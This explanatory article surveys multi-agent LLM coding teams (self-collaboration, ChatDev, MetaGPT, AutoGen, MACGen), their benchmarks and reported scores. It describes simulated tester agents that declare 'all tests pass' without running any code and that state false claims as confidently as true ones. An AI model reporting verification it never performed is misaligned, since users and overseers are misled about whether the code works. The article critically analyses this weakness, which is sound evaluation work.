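# Multi-agent conversation frameworks for code generation, and what the tester role verifies

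## What is a role-played programming team, and how is its code graded?

A role-played programming team is a set of conversations with a large language model, each with its own job in a software project. One plans, one writes code, one may review the code, and one, the tester, reports whether the code works. A controlling script passes messages between them until the tester reports no more problems or the script reaches a fixed number of rounds. Researchers have built these systems, also called multi-agent frameworks, since 2023, often using a single model for every role.

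The team can stop work based on the tester's report. But a language model can write "all tests pass" without anyone running the code, and the tester in an early team of analyst, coder and tester from 2023 worked without running it. What can we conclude about the code from such a report?

### From a written requirement to a program

Program synthesis means producing a program automatically from a statement of what it should do. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) traces the goal back to the 1940s and 50s. Classical methods required a formal statement, either a set of logical constraints or a list of inputs with their outputs, and mostly produced programs in small special-purpose languages. With language models, the statement can be a sentence or two of English, perhaps with two or three examples, and the program can be in ordinary Python.

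A language model writes code by extending a text, called the prompt, one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how probable it is given everything before it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave their model Codex the first line of a Python function and its docstring, a plain-language description placed under the function's name. Codex continued the text, without using a Python interpreter, until it began something new, such as another function. Whatever it had written before that point was its answer.

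The same model behaves differently when given a different prompt. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "role instruction" for prompt text that tells the model which team member to play and what work that member must deliver. The paper's role instructions also describe the rest of the team and include the user's requirement, and each is given once, at the start of a conversation. All three team members were the same version of ChatGPT, so the coder and the tester differed only in their instructions and the messages they had seen. If the model misunderstands a requirement, both may misunderstand it in the same way.

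An agent is a model with its own instruction and context. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, He, Treude and Lo (2024) add an objective, a memory, a way to perceive its surroundings, a range of actions, and a step in which the agent reconsiders its results. The range of actions matters most for a tester, because some agents can call a tool that executes code, while others can only write about running it.

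### Where the team idea came from

The role-playing half comes from *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), a system developed at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. A person provides a rough idea and two roles, for example a stock market trading bot, with a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent first turns the idea into a specific task. Each of the two players then receives a system message, a standing instruction that declares its role, and they begin prompting each other. The trader gives one instruction at a time, the programmer answers with a solution, and both messages join the shared history that the trader uses to write the next instruction.

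In early trials, agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back, gave empty replies or fell into endless loops, so the prompts include lines such as "Never flip roles!" The conversation ends when the agent playing the user decides the task is done. Human raters and GPT-4 preferred the results to a single answer from the same kind of model. These preferences show how the solutions looked to a judge.

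The other half came from human software teams. People divide large projects because smaller pieces are easier to manage and a second person catches mistakes the first one missed. In the waterfall process, a classic way to organise this work, analysis comes first, then coding, then testing, and each stage uses the output of the one before. Dong, Jiang and colleagues took a simplified waterfall with those three stages and added feedback, so problems found in one stage go back to the previous one for repair.

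Chen and colleagues point out that developers judge code by whether it passes tests, and that some teams write the tests before the program. A human tester who reports a pass has normally run the code, so the word "tester" suggests that a model in that role does too. Whether it does depends on the framework's design.

### Reading, predicting and running

A test case has two parts, an input and the output that the program should give for it, called the expected output. One task that Chen and colleagues wrote asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones standing in even positions. Suppose a coder submits this:

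```python
def solution(lst):
    picked = lst[::2]
    return sum(picked)
```

The second line takes every other number, starting with the first, which is right because Python counts positions from zero. The third line adds them up. Nothing checks whether a number is odd, so the function is wrong. The task description comes with three examples, which can serve as test cases:

| Input | Expected output | What the faulty function returns |
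|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 54 |

A reviewer may notice the missing check just by reading the code, without considering any input. Reading can catch a fault that no test case triggers, but the reviewer may also miss a fault because the code looks tidy.

Predicting the output means working out what the code will do with a particular input without running it. For the third row, that means picking out 30 and 24 and adding them to get 54. A language model that does this correctly has found the bug. However, the model usually also has the requirement in its context, and the requirement implies an answer of 0. If the model writes down what a correct program would return instead of what this one returns, it will report a pass.

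Running the function removes that risk, because the interpreter has no access to the requirement. The function returns 54, which a script compares with 0. But a real test run checks only the inputs that somebody tried. This faulty function passes every test if the tests cover only the first two rows, and a tester that approves it has produced a false pass.

The expected output of a test can also be wrong. Someone who counts positions from one would find 8 and 1 in the even positions of [5, 8, 7, 1] and write 1 as the expected answer. A correct program would then fail the test, and the tester would report a bug that doesn't exist. This is a risk when the same model writes both the code and the tests.

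Running code also takes work and computing time, so a designer might leave it out. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps an untrusted program away from the host computer and the network, before they ran anything their model wrote. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists other burdens: someone must supply adequate tests, install the libraries the code needs, and provide the computing time.

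### How researchers grade the result

Researchers grade the final program separately by running it, regardless of what the team's tester concluded. Comparing the program's text with a known correct solution is easier but works badly. *CodeScore* gives an example with bubble sort, a standard sorting routine. On BLEU, a common measure of text overlap, a copy that won't compile because of one wrong symbol scores 0.961 out of 1, while a correct version written in a different style scores 0.204.

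The usual grade is pass@1, the share of tasks whose single submitted program passes all the hidden tests, meaning tests that the team never saw. Chen and colleagues estimated a more general version, pass@k, which credits a task if any of k programs passes. They drew n = 200 programs per task, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With k = 1 it becomes (n − c)/n, and the score for a task is c/n. Researchers still use the measure in this form, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

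Pass@1 gives a program that fails one test in a hundred the same zero as one that crashes immediately. In the HumanEval data that Dong, Ding and colleagues assembled for *CodeScore*, generated programs passed 37% of their tests on average, but only 16% passed all of them. The difference comes from programs that pass some tests but not others, and these are roughly the ones where a tester can help by finding the remaining fault.

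Two collections of tasks dominate the early literature. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval by hand, because their model's training data already contained solutions to many public problems. For MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), Austin and colleagues had crowdworkers write 974 small tasks, each with a description of about a sentence, a solution and three tests.

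Some MBPP tasks had unclear requirements or mismatched tests. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without giving further details. Austin and colleagues therefore checked and edited a subset by hand. They counted 426 tasks in it, while the cleaned version that Dong, Jiang and colleagues used has 427. On 100 tasks that appear in both the original and edited versions, the same model's success rate rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, so these flaws had caused a good part of the apparent failure.

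In the original MBPP experiments, the prompt contained all three tests used for grading, so a program could in principle pass by returning the three listed answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this with extra tests and found that it happened only occasionally.

Three tests, or seven or eight, let a lot of faulty code through. Hence the ET versions of both benchmarks, which keep the tasks and add tests:

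| Benchmark | Tests per task, on average |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 |
| HumanEval-ET | about 108 |
| MBPP | 3 |
| MBPP-ET | about 102 |

The added tests come from *CodeScore*. A script inferred what type of input each task takes, generated many inputs of that type, and ran the reference solution on them to obtain the expected outputs. This takes little effort, but any error in the reference solution carries over into the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. It introduced another extension, HumanEval+, with corrected solutions and about 80 times as many tests. Some programs had counted as correct only because the original tests were too few, and models' pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% on HumanEval+.

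### Where these benchmarks stand now

In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt each. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) reports that the leading models had passed 90% by 2024. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) measured single-attempt scores on the harder HumanEval+ for models working alone, with 96.40% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 96.06% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model. Kadam treats HumanEval+ and its MBPP counterpart as "legacy anchors" to earlier work. The field has moved on to repairing real software projects, but the best-known benchmark for this, SWE-bench Verified, also leaves little room for improvement, with a top score of 97% in September 2026.

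High scores on HumanEval may also reflect memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models by giving each a few solved examples and one task, then letting it keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other HumanEval tasks that were not in its prompt, along with their reference solutions and, in one case, the original's spelling mistake. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, and the other two models reproduced under 10%. MBPP leaked much less, 9.2% at worst. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked tasks, ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.66. That drop overstates the effect of memorization, since the model could perhaps have solved many of those tasks without it, but nobody can tell from the score how many.

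Papers on new prompting methods, such as *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025), still report results on these benchmarks, including the ET versions. Scores from 2023 are out of date as measures of what leading models can do, but they are still somewhat useful for comparing designs. If two designs used the same model on the same tasks, memorised answers probably helped both, so the gap between their scores is still some evidence about the designs. Repeating such a comparison on HumanEval+ with a 2026 model would show very little, because a model that already solves 96% of the 164 tasks leaves about six for a tester to help fix.

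## How do the analyst, coder and tester work together in the original design?

Dong and colleagues at Peking University first described self-collaboration, their team of analyst, coder and tester, in an April 2023 preprint. They published a revised version in the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* and presented it at ASE, a software engineering conference, in October 2024. In *OpenCollab*, Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026) call self-collaboration the first multi-agent system for coding, but this assessment isn't independent, because Yihong Dong and Xue Jiang worked on both papers.

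### One run, step by step

The framework splits a task into stages and puts a type of role in charge of each stage. The roles exchange text through a shared blackboard, a common store where each role posts its output and reads what it needs from the others. For a requirement x, a run of the three-role team goes like this:

1. The analyst reads x and posts a plan.
2. The coder reads x and the plan, and posts a program.
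3. The tester reads the program and posts a report.
4. If the report lists problems, the coder posts a repaired program and the tester reports on that one.
5. The run ends when the tester reports no remaining problem, or when the roles reach the maximum number of interactions, which was four in the experiments.

Dong and colleagues define the output of stage t, written s_t, as the text that maximises

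P(s_t | s_<t, R, x)

Here s_<t stands for the earlier outputs that this stage depends on, R for the role in charge, and x for the requirement. The formula picks the text with the highest probability given those three things. Dong and colleagues approximate this by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the model takes the most probable next piece each time instead of searching through all possible texts.

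The same formula covers the plan, the program and the test report, and it does not depend on what the program does when it runs. The tester's report is a probable continuation of the text the tester was given, so it can be false.

A second formula keeps track of y, the program that the team will submit:

y_t = f(s_t, y_<t)

In this team, the update rule f changes the program y only at the coding stage, so plans and test reports leave it as it is. The tester can therefore affect the submission only by prompting a repair or ending the run. If the run reaches the limit of four before the tester ends it, the team submits its latest program, even if the last test report listed problems with it.

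The framework also lets stages run in parallel when they don't need each other's output. For a website, work on the front end, back end and database could proceed in parallel once the analyst has defined how they connect. The three-role team can't do this because each stage needs the output of the one before.

The fixed order guarantees that the tester gets a turn. Agents that decide for themselves whether to hand work over often don't. Hsu and colleagues logged every step such teams took on real software repairs. Their reference team, a lead agent that could call on two coders, followed its declared organisation in only 47.2% of runs (95% confidence interval 30.4 to 64.5). Some leads briefed their teammates and then did the work themselves, while others used up their budget before handing anything over. An analyst, coder and tester arranged in a ring followed their declared organisation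 in 91.7% of runs, but their prompts made the handoffs mandatory. The software that accompanies the paper includes a new Self-Collaboration team. According to OpenCollab (2026), its coder and tester have separate workspaces, and the analyst adopts the coder's changes before testing starts.

### What the role instructions ask for

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues list the duties from the 2023 team's role instructions, leaving out the sentences that tell the model to play a role:

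| Role | Duties | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Split the requirement into subproblems that are easy to solve, and outline the program's major steps | Keep the plan high-level, without implementation details |
| Coder, first version | Write efficient, readable Python that meets the requirement and follows the plan | Don't explain the code |
| Coder, repair | Fix or improve the code according to the test report | Don't introduce new bugs or slow the program down, and don't explain the code |
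| Tester | Test whether the code does what the requirement asks, report any problems, and write "Code Test Passed" if it passes | Be concise, and don't suggest error handling or exception handling |

Exception handling is code that deals with unexpected situations, for instance by stopping with an error message when the input is invalid. The ban on suggesting it affects the team's errors.

In the paper's main text, unlike in the appendix, the tester's report also covers readability and maintainability (how easy the code would be to change later). A tester could therefore send back a correct program because it is hard to read. The coder may then "fix or improve" it, and any rewrite might break it.

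Dong and colleagues apparently worked out how much to write in a role instruction by trial and error. In the preprint, they say that more detail makes the model behave more as intended. In the journal version, they recommend a clear description without excess words.

### Why the tester runs nothing

The tester's first duty is to test the code, but it cannot run any. Dong and colleagues chose to "use the model to simulate the testing process" instead of bringing in a compiler and test cases, for the sake of "avoiding external efforts". In the preprint, they add that simulation makes it easier for the roles to interact, and they leave external tools to future work.

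"External efforts" presumably means writing tests and setting up a sandbox, which is reasonable to skip for a prototype. A simulated tester needs only one more prompt. Dong and colleagues also tried adding a compiler to the team, and the score was about the same.

In a variant without role-play, Dong and colleagues put four finished test reports in the prompt for the model to imitate. The reports, which are in the appendix, give an idea of what simulated testing can look like. Three of them contain claims that anyone can refute by reading or running the code.

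The first is about a function that should find the nth prime Fibonacci number. The report is wrong that the helper function `is_prime` returns True for 1, because the helper's opening lines return False for 1 and all lower numbers. But it is right that the main function returns the second-to-last number in its list. Because of this bug, the function returns 1 instead of 2 when asked for the first prime Fibonacci number.

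In the second report, the tester criticises a comparison function for returning None when its two inputs are equal, although the requirement asks for this. It also correctly reports that the function converts a number supplied as a string to a numeric type, when it should return the original string.

The fourth report is a false alarm. The function was required to sort the values at even positions of a list, and it does so correctly. According to the report, it should have sorted the even numbers instead. The "modified code" in this example is written differently but gives the same results.

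These reports were prompt material, so they don't show how often the team's own tester was wrong. But their true and false claims are stated with equal certainty, and a coder that receives such a report has no test results to show which claims are true.

### An example from HumanEval

The main worked example in the paper comes from HumanEval. The analyst breaks the requirement into subtasks and writes a plan, and the coder's program follows the plan almost step for step. It includes this line:

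```python
lst = list(set(lst))
```

A Python set holds each value only once, so converting a list to a set and back removes duplicates, and [4, 4, 6] ends up with a single 4. The tester reports that the line may remove duplicate elements, which could make the program fail some edge cases, and recommends deleting it. The coder does so. The tester then examines the new version, finds no issues, and declares that all tests pass, which ends the run.

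The tester's first report is useful, but it is really a reviewer's finding, because anyone who knows what a set does can see the problem by reading the line. In the second report, the tester declared that all tests had passed, although nobody had run any. It had only failed to notice anything else wrong with the code. The final program may well be correct, but the tester could have written the same sentence about a program with a bug it had overlooked.

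### The scores, and why there are two baselines

Dong and colleagues ran the main comparison with GPT-3.5 and later repeated it with GPT-4. The pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

| | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 57.3 | 42.7 | 52.2 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 team | 74.4 | 56.1 | 68.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4 alone | 67.7 | 50.6 | 68.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4 team | 90.2 | 70.7 | 78.9 | 62.1 |

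The method needs no training and runs no code. The GPT-3.5 team solved about 28 more of the 164 HumanEval tasks than GPT-3.5 alone. It also beat a single GPT-4 on HumanEval and matched it on MBPP.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the team gained simply because it got several attempts at improving its program. They told a single GPT-3.5 "Please improve this code" up to ten times. Its HumanEval score fell slightly, to 55.5, and its MBPP score fell to 45.7. The model tended to change edge-case handling that was already correct. So the plan, the reports, or both must have contributed something that repetition didn't.

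The GPT-4 team's score is almost 20 points lower on HumanEval-ET than on HumanEval, so about a fifth of its programs passed the original tests but failed the longer set. The paper doesn't report how many of these programs the tester had approved, so we can't tell how many were false passes and how many came from runs that reached the limit.

The absolute gains were smaller on harder tasks. On the competition level of APPS, a collection of programming contest and interview problems, the GPT-3.5 team went from 1.2 to 3.4. The paper lists this as an improvement of 183.3%, which is a relative figure. On CoderEval, which includes functions that depend on other code in a project, the average rose from 19.8 to 29.1. Smaller models benefited less. Among the open models that Dong and colleagues tried, teamwork began to help at around 7 billion parameters.

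The paper has two easily confused HumanEval baselines for GPT-3.5 working alone, 57.3 in the table above and 45.1 in other experiments. The difference comes from the prompt. The higher score used a prompt with the task description, the function's signature (its name, its inputs and often their types) and a few examples of its use, while the lower score used only the description. Dong and colleagues consider the description alone closer to real work, where users rarely supply a signature, and they used it for most of their further experiments.

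When the prompt included the signature and examples, the team raised the score from 57.3 to 74.4, a gain of 17.1 points. With only the description, the score rose from 45.1 to 63.5, or 18.4 points. Comparing 45.1 with 74.4 would give a gain of 29.3 points, but over a third of that would come from the better prompt.

### How much the rounds add

The experiment on rounds used the description-only prompt. Dong and colleagues varied the maximum number of interactions between roles and got these scores:

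| Benchmark | No interaction | At most one | At most two | At most four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 45.1 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| HumanEval-ET | 35.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| MBPP | 47.5 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| MBPP-ET | 34.3 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 |

Most of the HumanEval gain, 15.3 points out of 18.4, comes with the first interaction. The coder works alone when there are no interactions, so the first one adds the analyst's plan as well as the tester. An analyst and a coder without a tester scored 54.9, so the plan, rather than the tester, could explain nearly 10 of those 15.3 points.

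Adding the tester to the analyst and coder raised the score from 54.9 to 63.5. But when the prompt also contained the signature and examples, the analyst and coder reached 73.5 without a tester, and adding one raised the score by only 0.9 points, or one or two tasks. The examples may have cleared up the misunderstandings that the tester would otherwise have caught. The tester therefore contributed very little to the best-known result, the rise from 57.3 to 74.4.

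Going from one interaction to four added 3.1 points on HumanEval, or about five tasks. Dong and colleagues stopped at four because GPT-3.5 could handle only a limited amount of text. Allowing more interactions might not have helped much, because a run ends as soon as the tester approves a program, even a faulty one.

### Where the errors came from

Dong and colleagues also manually reviewed the HumanEval tasks that the team failed and judged which role was responsible. Most of the errors came from the coder, and the researchers attributed these to the limits of the underlying model. The analyst's errors came mainly from ambiguous or incomplete requirements.

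The paper reports that the team corrected "18.4% of tasks unpassed by coder". This figure equals the difference between 63.5 and 45.1, so it seems to be a share of all 164 tasks. It would be about a third of the tasks that the coder failed.

Dong and colleagues put the chance that the analyst or tester would lead the program away from the requirement at less than 1%, and call the system "relatively reliable". This may hold for HumanEval, but it doesn't fit their MBPP results. With the description-only prompt, a coder and tester scored 64.9, and adding the analyst lowered that to 55.5. They suggest that some MBPP tasks have unusual input and output formats, and that the analyst's plan pushed the coder towards more conventional ones. They also suspect that the model had seen some of the tasks in training.

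The tester's errors mostly involved exception handling. It advised the coder to add checks, and some programs then raised an error where the hidden tests required a value. For example, the earlier function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions would naturally return 0 for an empty list. If the tester recommends rejecting empty lists and the coder complies, the function raises an error and fails any test that requires 0 for that input. Dong and colleagues point out that such checks tend to make a program safer, and in other settings a user might welcome them. Still, the tester's role instruction explicitly ruled out such advice, so the model evidently didn't always follow it.

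## How did later teams organise the conversation, and what does a reviewer add?

In the original team, the tester both read the code for faults and declared whether the tests passed. Two larger teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT, followed later in 2023, with roles borrowed from a software company. ChatDev gave the job of reading the code to a separate reviewer. More roles mean more messages, so the designers also had to decide who talks to whom and how much each agent sees. ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, while MetaGPT's write documents for each other.

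### ChatDev's chain of chats

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, simulate a company with roles such as CEO, CTO, programmer, reviewer and tester. The user asks for a whole program, for instance a game of Gomoku, and the company works through a "chat chain" of three phases with five subtasks:

| Phase | Subtasks |
|---|---|
| Design | Deciding what to build |
| Coding | Writing the code, then completing unfinished parts |
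| Testing | Reviewing the code by reading it, then running the program |

Each subtask involves only two agents. An instructor gives directions, and an assistant proposes a solution in text or code. During code review, for example, the reviewer instructs and the programmer revises. Qian and colleagues used pairs because two agents reach agreement more easily than a larger group.

The pairs work much like the trader and the programmer in CAMEL. When the two agents agree, the assistant starts its reply with a fixed marker to make the solution easy to find. A subtask also ends after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Unchanged code is a reasonable sign that more conversation won't help, but the agents may have run out of ideas while the program is still wrong.

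To stay within GPT-3.5's text limit, ChatDev has separate rules for what agents remember within a phase and between phases. Within a phase, they keep everything they have told each other. After t exchanges, this short-term memory is

M_t = ⟨(I_1, A_1), (I_2, A_2), …, (I_t, A_t)⟩

where each I is an instruction and each A the assistant's answer. The instructor writes the next instruction, I_(t+1), from M_t, and the assistant answers it from M_t and the new instruction. Between phases, the agents pass on only results. At the start of phase i + 1, the instructor receives its new prompt together with

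τ(M¹) ∪ τ(M²) ∪ … ∪ τ(Mⁱ)

Here Mʲ is the full conversation from phase j, and τ extracts the solution the pair agreed on. The reviewer therefore sees the finished design and code, but none of the discussion behind them. This keeps prompts short, but the reviewer can't check the code against any detail that an earlier pair settled in conversation and left out of their solution.

ChatDev's other addition deals with vague instructions, which Qian and colleagues found often led to incomplete or faulty code. Normally the assistant answers an instruction straight away. In what they call communicative dehallucination, the two agents briefly swap roles, and the assistant first asks for specifics, such as the exact name of a library and the class it needs. The instructor replies, and the assistant may ask again before writing code. The pairs do this during code completion, review and testing, one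 issue at a time.

Asking first seems to help, since the overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309 without it. But the instructor is the same GPT-3.5 model with a different prompt. It can make an instruction more precise, but it may invent a library name if the model doesn't know the right one.

### MetaGPT's documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, compare conversation between many agents to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. They also expected agents playing colleagues to waste words on small talk, such as asking whether the other had eaten lunch. So each of their five roles has to produce documents or code in a set format:

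| Role | Output |
|---|---|
| Product manager | A requirements document with goals, user stories and a comparison with rival products |
| Architect | A list of files, the data structures and interfaces, and a diagram of how the parts call each other |
| Project manager | A list of tasks, organised by code file |
| Engineer | The code |
| QA (quality assurance) engineer | Unit tests, which check single parts of the program |

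The agents publish these outputs to a shared message pool, which resembles the blackboard in the original team except that each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document and can mostly ignore what the QA engineer publishes. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived. The engineer can look up the original requirements, so it doesn't have to rely on the architect's version.

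### One request in both systems

An appendix to the MetaGPT paper shows a request passing through all five roles, although it seems to combine two runs by mistake. The user asks for a drawing program, but the documents describe a colour meter, a small desktop tool that displays the red, green and blue values of the colour under the mouse pointer.

The product manager writes that the colour meter should be easy to use, accurate and up to date as the pointer moves, and compares it with existing colour pickers. The architect chooses Tkinter, a standard Python library, for the window and the Pillow library for reading the screen, then lists the files. In the design document's section for anything unclear, the architect writes, "The requirement is clear to me." The project manager turns the file list into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the QA engineer adds tests.

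The appendix prints one of the code files, `color_picker.py`, which opens a standard dialog for picking a colour. The file doesn't read the screen, so the screen-reading part of the architect's plan must be in another file or missing.

In ChatDev, the same request would start with a conversation about who will use the tool and what its window should look like. A programmer would then write a complete first version and fill in any gaps. If the reviewer noticed that the program didn't read the screen, it would ask the programmer to fix this. The programmer could ask which library to use, the reviewer might suggest Pillow, and the programmer would revise the code. The review would continue until they agreed or reached one of the limits, and then the tester would run the program.

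An advantage of the chat is that agents can ask questions. In MetaGPT, the architect could have recorded a doubt in its document, but no step in the workflow requires the product manager to answer it. MetaGPT's documents do list the intended files and interfaces before anyone writes code, which makes a missing piece easier to spot.

The ChatDev and MetaGPT papers each compare the two systems, and each reports better results for its own. Qian and colleagues ran both on GPT-3.5, and 88% of ChatDev's programs compiled and ran directly, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Hong and colleagues had people grade programs for seven tasks from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25.

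The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. In another test by Hong and colleagues, on five tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The systems also differ in their roles, prompts and testing, not just in how their agents communicate, so neither comparison can show whether documents work better than chat.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, come closer to isolating this. Their team has a planner, a security advisor, a coder and a reviewer, and its job is to write code that both works and is secure. Normally, an agent receives only finished products from the others, such as a plan or a list of guidelines. In a second version, the agents up to the coder also received all the earlier agents' intermediate reasoning, and the reviewer checked function and security in one continuous session instead of two separate ones. The table gives the percentage of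 programs that were both correct and secure:

| Benchmark and model | Finished products only | Shared context |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 70.6 | 68.9 |
| CWEval, GPT-4o-mini | 66.4 | 46.2 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 31.1 | 22.5 |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o-mini | 21.9 | 19.6 |

CWEval has 119 short programming tasks, while BaxBench tasks require writing the complete server side of a web application. Sharing everything lowered the score in all four cases, but by very different amounts. The 1.7-point gap in the first row is a difference of only two tasks.

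Yu and colleagues also give an example of a shared conversation misleading a reviewer. In a team where one critic checks function and another checks security, the function critic read the security critic's comments and began commenting on security too. It missed a plain logic error, in which the code looked up the full path of a file that didn't exist yet and got nothing back. ChatDev avoids some of this problem because it too passes only solutions from one phase to the next.

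### AutoGen, and where the frameworks stand in 2026

ChatDev and MetaGPT each provide a ready-made company of agents, while *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) offers a toolkit with which developers can design their own. Its basic unit is the "conversable agent", which can send and receive messages and may use a language model, human input, tools or a combination of these. Each agent automatically replies to the messages it receives until a stopping condition is met, so a two-agent conversation needs no separate controller.

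The simplest AutoGen team has an assistant, which is a language model, and a user proxy, which stands in for a person. When the assistant proposes code, the user proxy passes on whatever the person types. If the person types nothing, the proxy runs the code and replies with the result.

For larger groups, a manager can choose the next speaker as the conversation develops and send that agent's message to everyone else. Developers can also set rules in Python, such as a maximum number of replies, or in the prompt, such as an instruction to fix the code if the last result was an error. A developer who rebuilt the analyst, coder and tester team would probably set a fixed speaking order in Python so that the tester always gets a turn.

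Microsoft developed AutoGen with several universities but has since replaced it with Microsoft Agent Framework. When the company released a preview of the new framework in 2025, it said AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, VentureBeat reported. By August 2026, Microsoft's *AutoGen* page described the project as community managed and directed new users to Agent Framework. The new framework keeps AutoGen's conversation patterns. Microsoft (2026) lists sequential, concurrent, handoff and group chat, and InfoQ (2025) also mentions debate and reflection.

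ChatDev has moved away from software teams. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release*, from January 2026, presents it as a general platform for setting up agents for many kinds of task without writing code. The original version, in which agents play a company's CEO, CTO and programmer, is now a "legacy" version on a separate branch, according to ChatDev's project page. OpenBMB's *Releases* include a later version, 2.1.0.

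MetaGPT's fixed sequence of roles did badly in a recent comparison. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on three jobs: analysing a dataset, repairing a library with planted bugs, and extending another library. All teams had five agents. Average accuracy was:

| Team | Accuracy |
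|---|---|
| MetaGPT's five roles | 33.9% |
| A leader who assigns work to four workers | 70.1% |
| Five equal agents | 73.9% |
| A leader and workers who keep revising a shared task plan | 79.7% |

Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that roles and tasks fixed in advance can't adapt when the work turns out differently from the plan, and that early mistakes carry into later steps. They designed the winning team themselves, and their test jobs don't suit MetaGPT especially well, because two of them start from existing code and MetaGPT was built to create new software from a short request. Still, MetaGPT's 33.9% is less than half the score of even a simple leader with workers. Today's coding agents with subagents are also closer to the leader-and-workers arrangement, since a main agent hands out work as needed, with no product manager or architect in a set order.

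### What a reviewer can find by reading

The reviewer role doesn't depend on any of these frameworks. In ChatDev, most of the messages after the design phase come from code review, and Qian and colleagues sorted the reviewer's comments by type. The most common complaint, in 34.85% of discussions, was that a method had not been implemented. In the colour meter, this might look as follows:

```python
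def read_pixel(x, y):
    pass  # TODO: get the colour at this position
```

The word `pass` tells Python to do nothing, so the function is valid code and returns None. A program that contains it may start, open a window and close without an error. A smoke test would miss the gap unless something in the program needed the colour, but anyone who reads the function can see that it is empty. Qian and colleagues trace these gaps mostly to unclear requirements and the model's tendency to leave placeholders.

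ChatDev's reviewers also often reported missing imports, the lines that make code from another file or library available. Their other comments concerned unused classes, rare exceptions and loops that might never end. The tests in the MetaGPT appendix also lack an import. They create a `ColorPicker`, but the line that should import it is only a comment, which Python ignores, so all the tests as printed would stop with an error.

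However, some import problems can't be seen by reading the code. When ChatDev's tester ran the programs after the review, about 46% of the errors were ModuleNotFound errors. This error means that the import line is there but Python can't find what it names, perhaps because the library wasn't installed on that computer. Qian and colleagues attribute these errors to the model forgetting import statements, but Python normally reports a forgotten import as a NameError, which made up only about 15% of the errors.

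Reporting a fault also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. During ChatDev's review stage, the share of programs that could run rose from 74% to 81%, but the share without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 57.5%, even though reviewers complained about placeholders most. Perhaps the programmer added new placeholders while revising other parts.

He and colleagues saw similar limits when they asked ChatDev for two classic games, again with GPT-3.5. It produced a working Snake game on the second attempt. It needed ten attempts to produce a playable Tetris, which still didn't remove completed rows, although the request had explicitly asked for this. A careful reader could have noticed the omission by comparing the code with the request. Review also overlooked errors in early versions of MetaGPT, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer run tests too.

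### What MACGen's reviewer adds

Yu and colleagues measured the reviewer's contribution separately. Their reviewer reads the code twice without running it. To check function, it summarises the task, describes an example use of the program, explains the code step by step and judges whether the code does what the task requires. To check security, it compares the code with the security advisor's guidelines and looks for other weaknesses. It may report a security problem only if it can give a concrete input that would trigger the problem.

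Another prompt turns the reviewer's findings into a fix of at most three lines and drops any suggestion that would break the program's function or change how other code calls it. The coder then revises the program, and the cycle can repeat once. The original team had no such filter for its tester's advice on exception handling.

CWEval checks each program with ordinary tests and with tests that try to exploit a specific security weakness. Yu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and different combinations of agents. Each cell below shows the percentage without a reviewer before the arrow and with one after it. The security column counts only programs that compile.

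| Agents besides the coder | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67 → 80.67 | 53.91 → 71.17 | 50.42 → 62.18 |
| Planner | 84.87 → 84.87 | 57.76 → 71.55 | 54.62 → 65.55 |
| Security advisor | 73.95 → 74.79 | 77.12 → 77.78 | 66.39 → 66.39 |
| Planner and security advisor | 78.99 → 79.83 | 77.59 → 79.31 | 68.07 → 70.59 |

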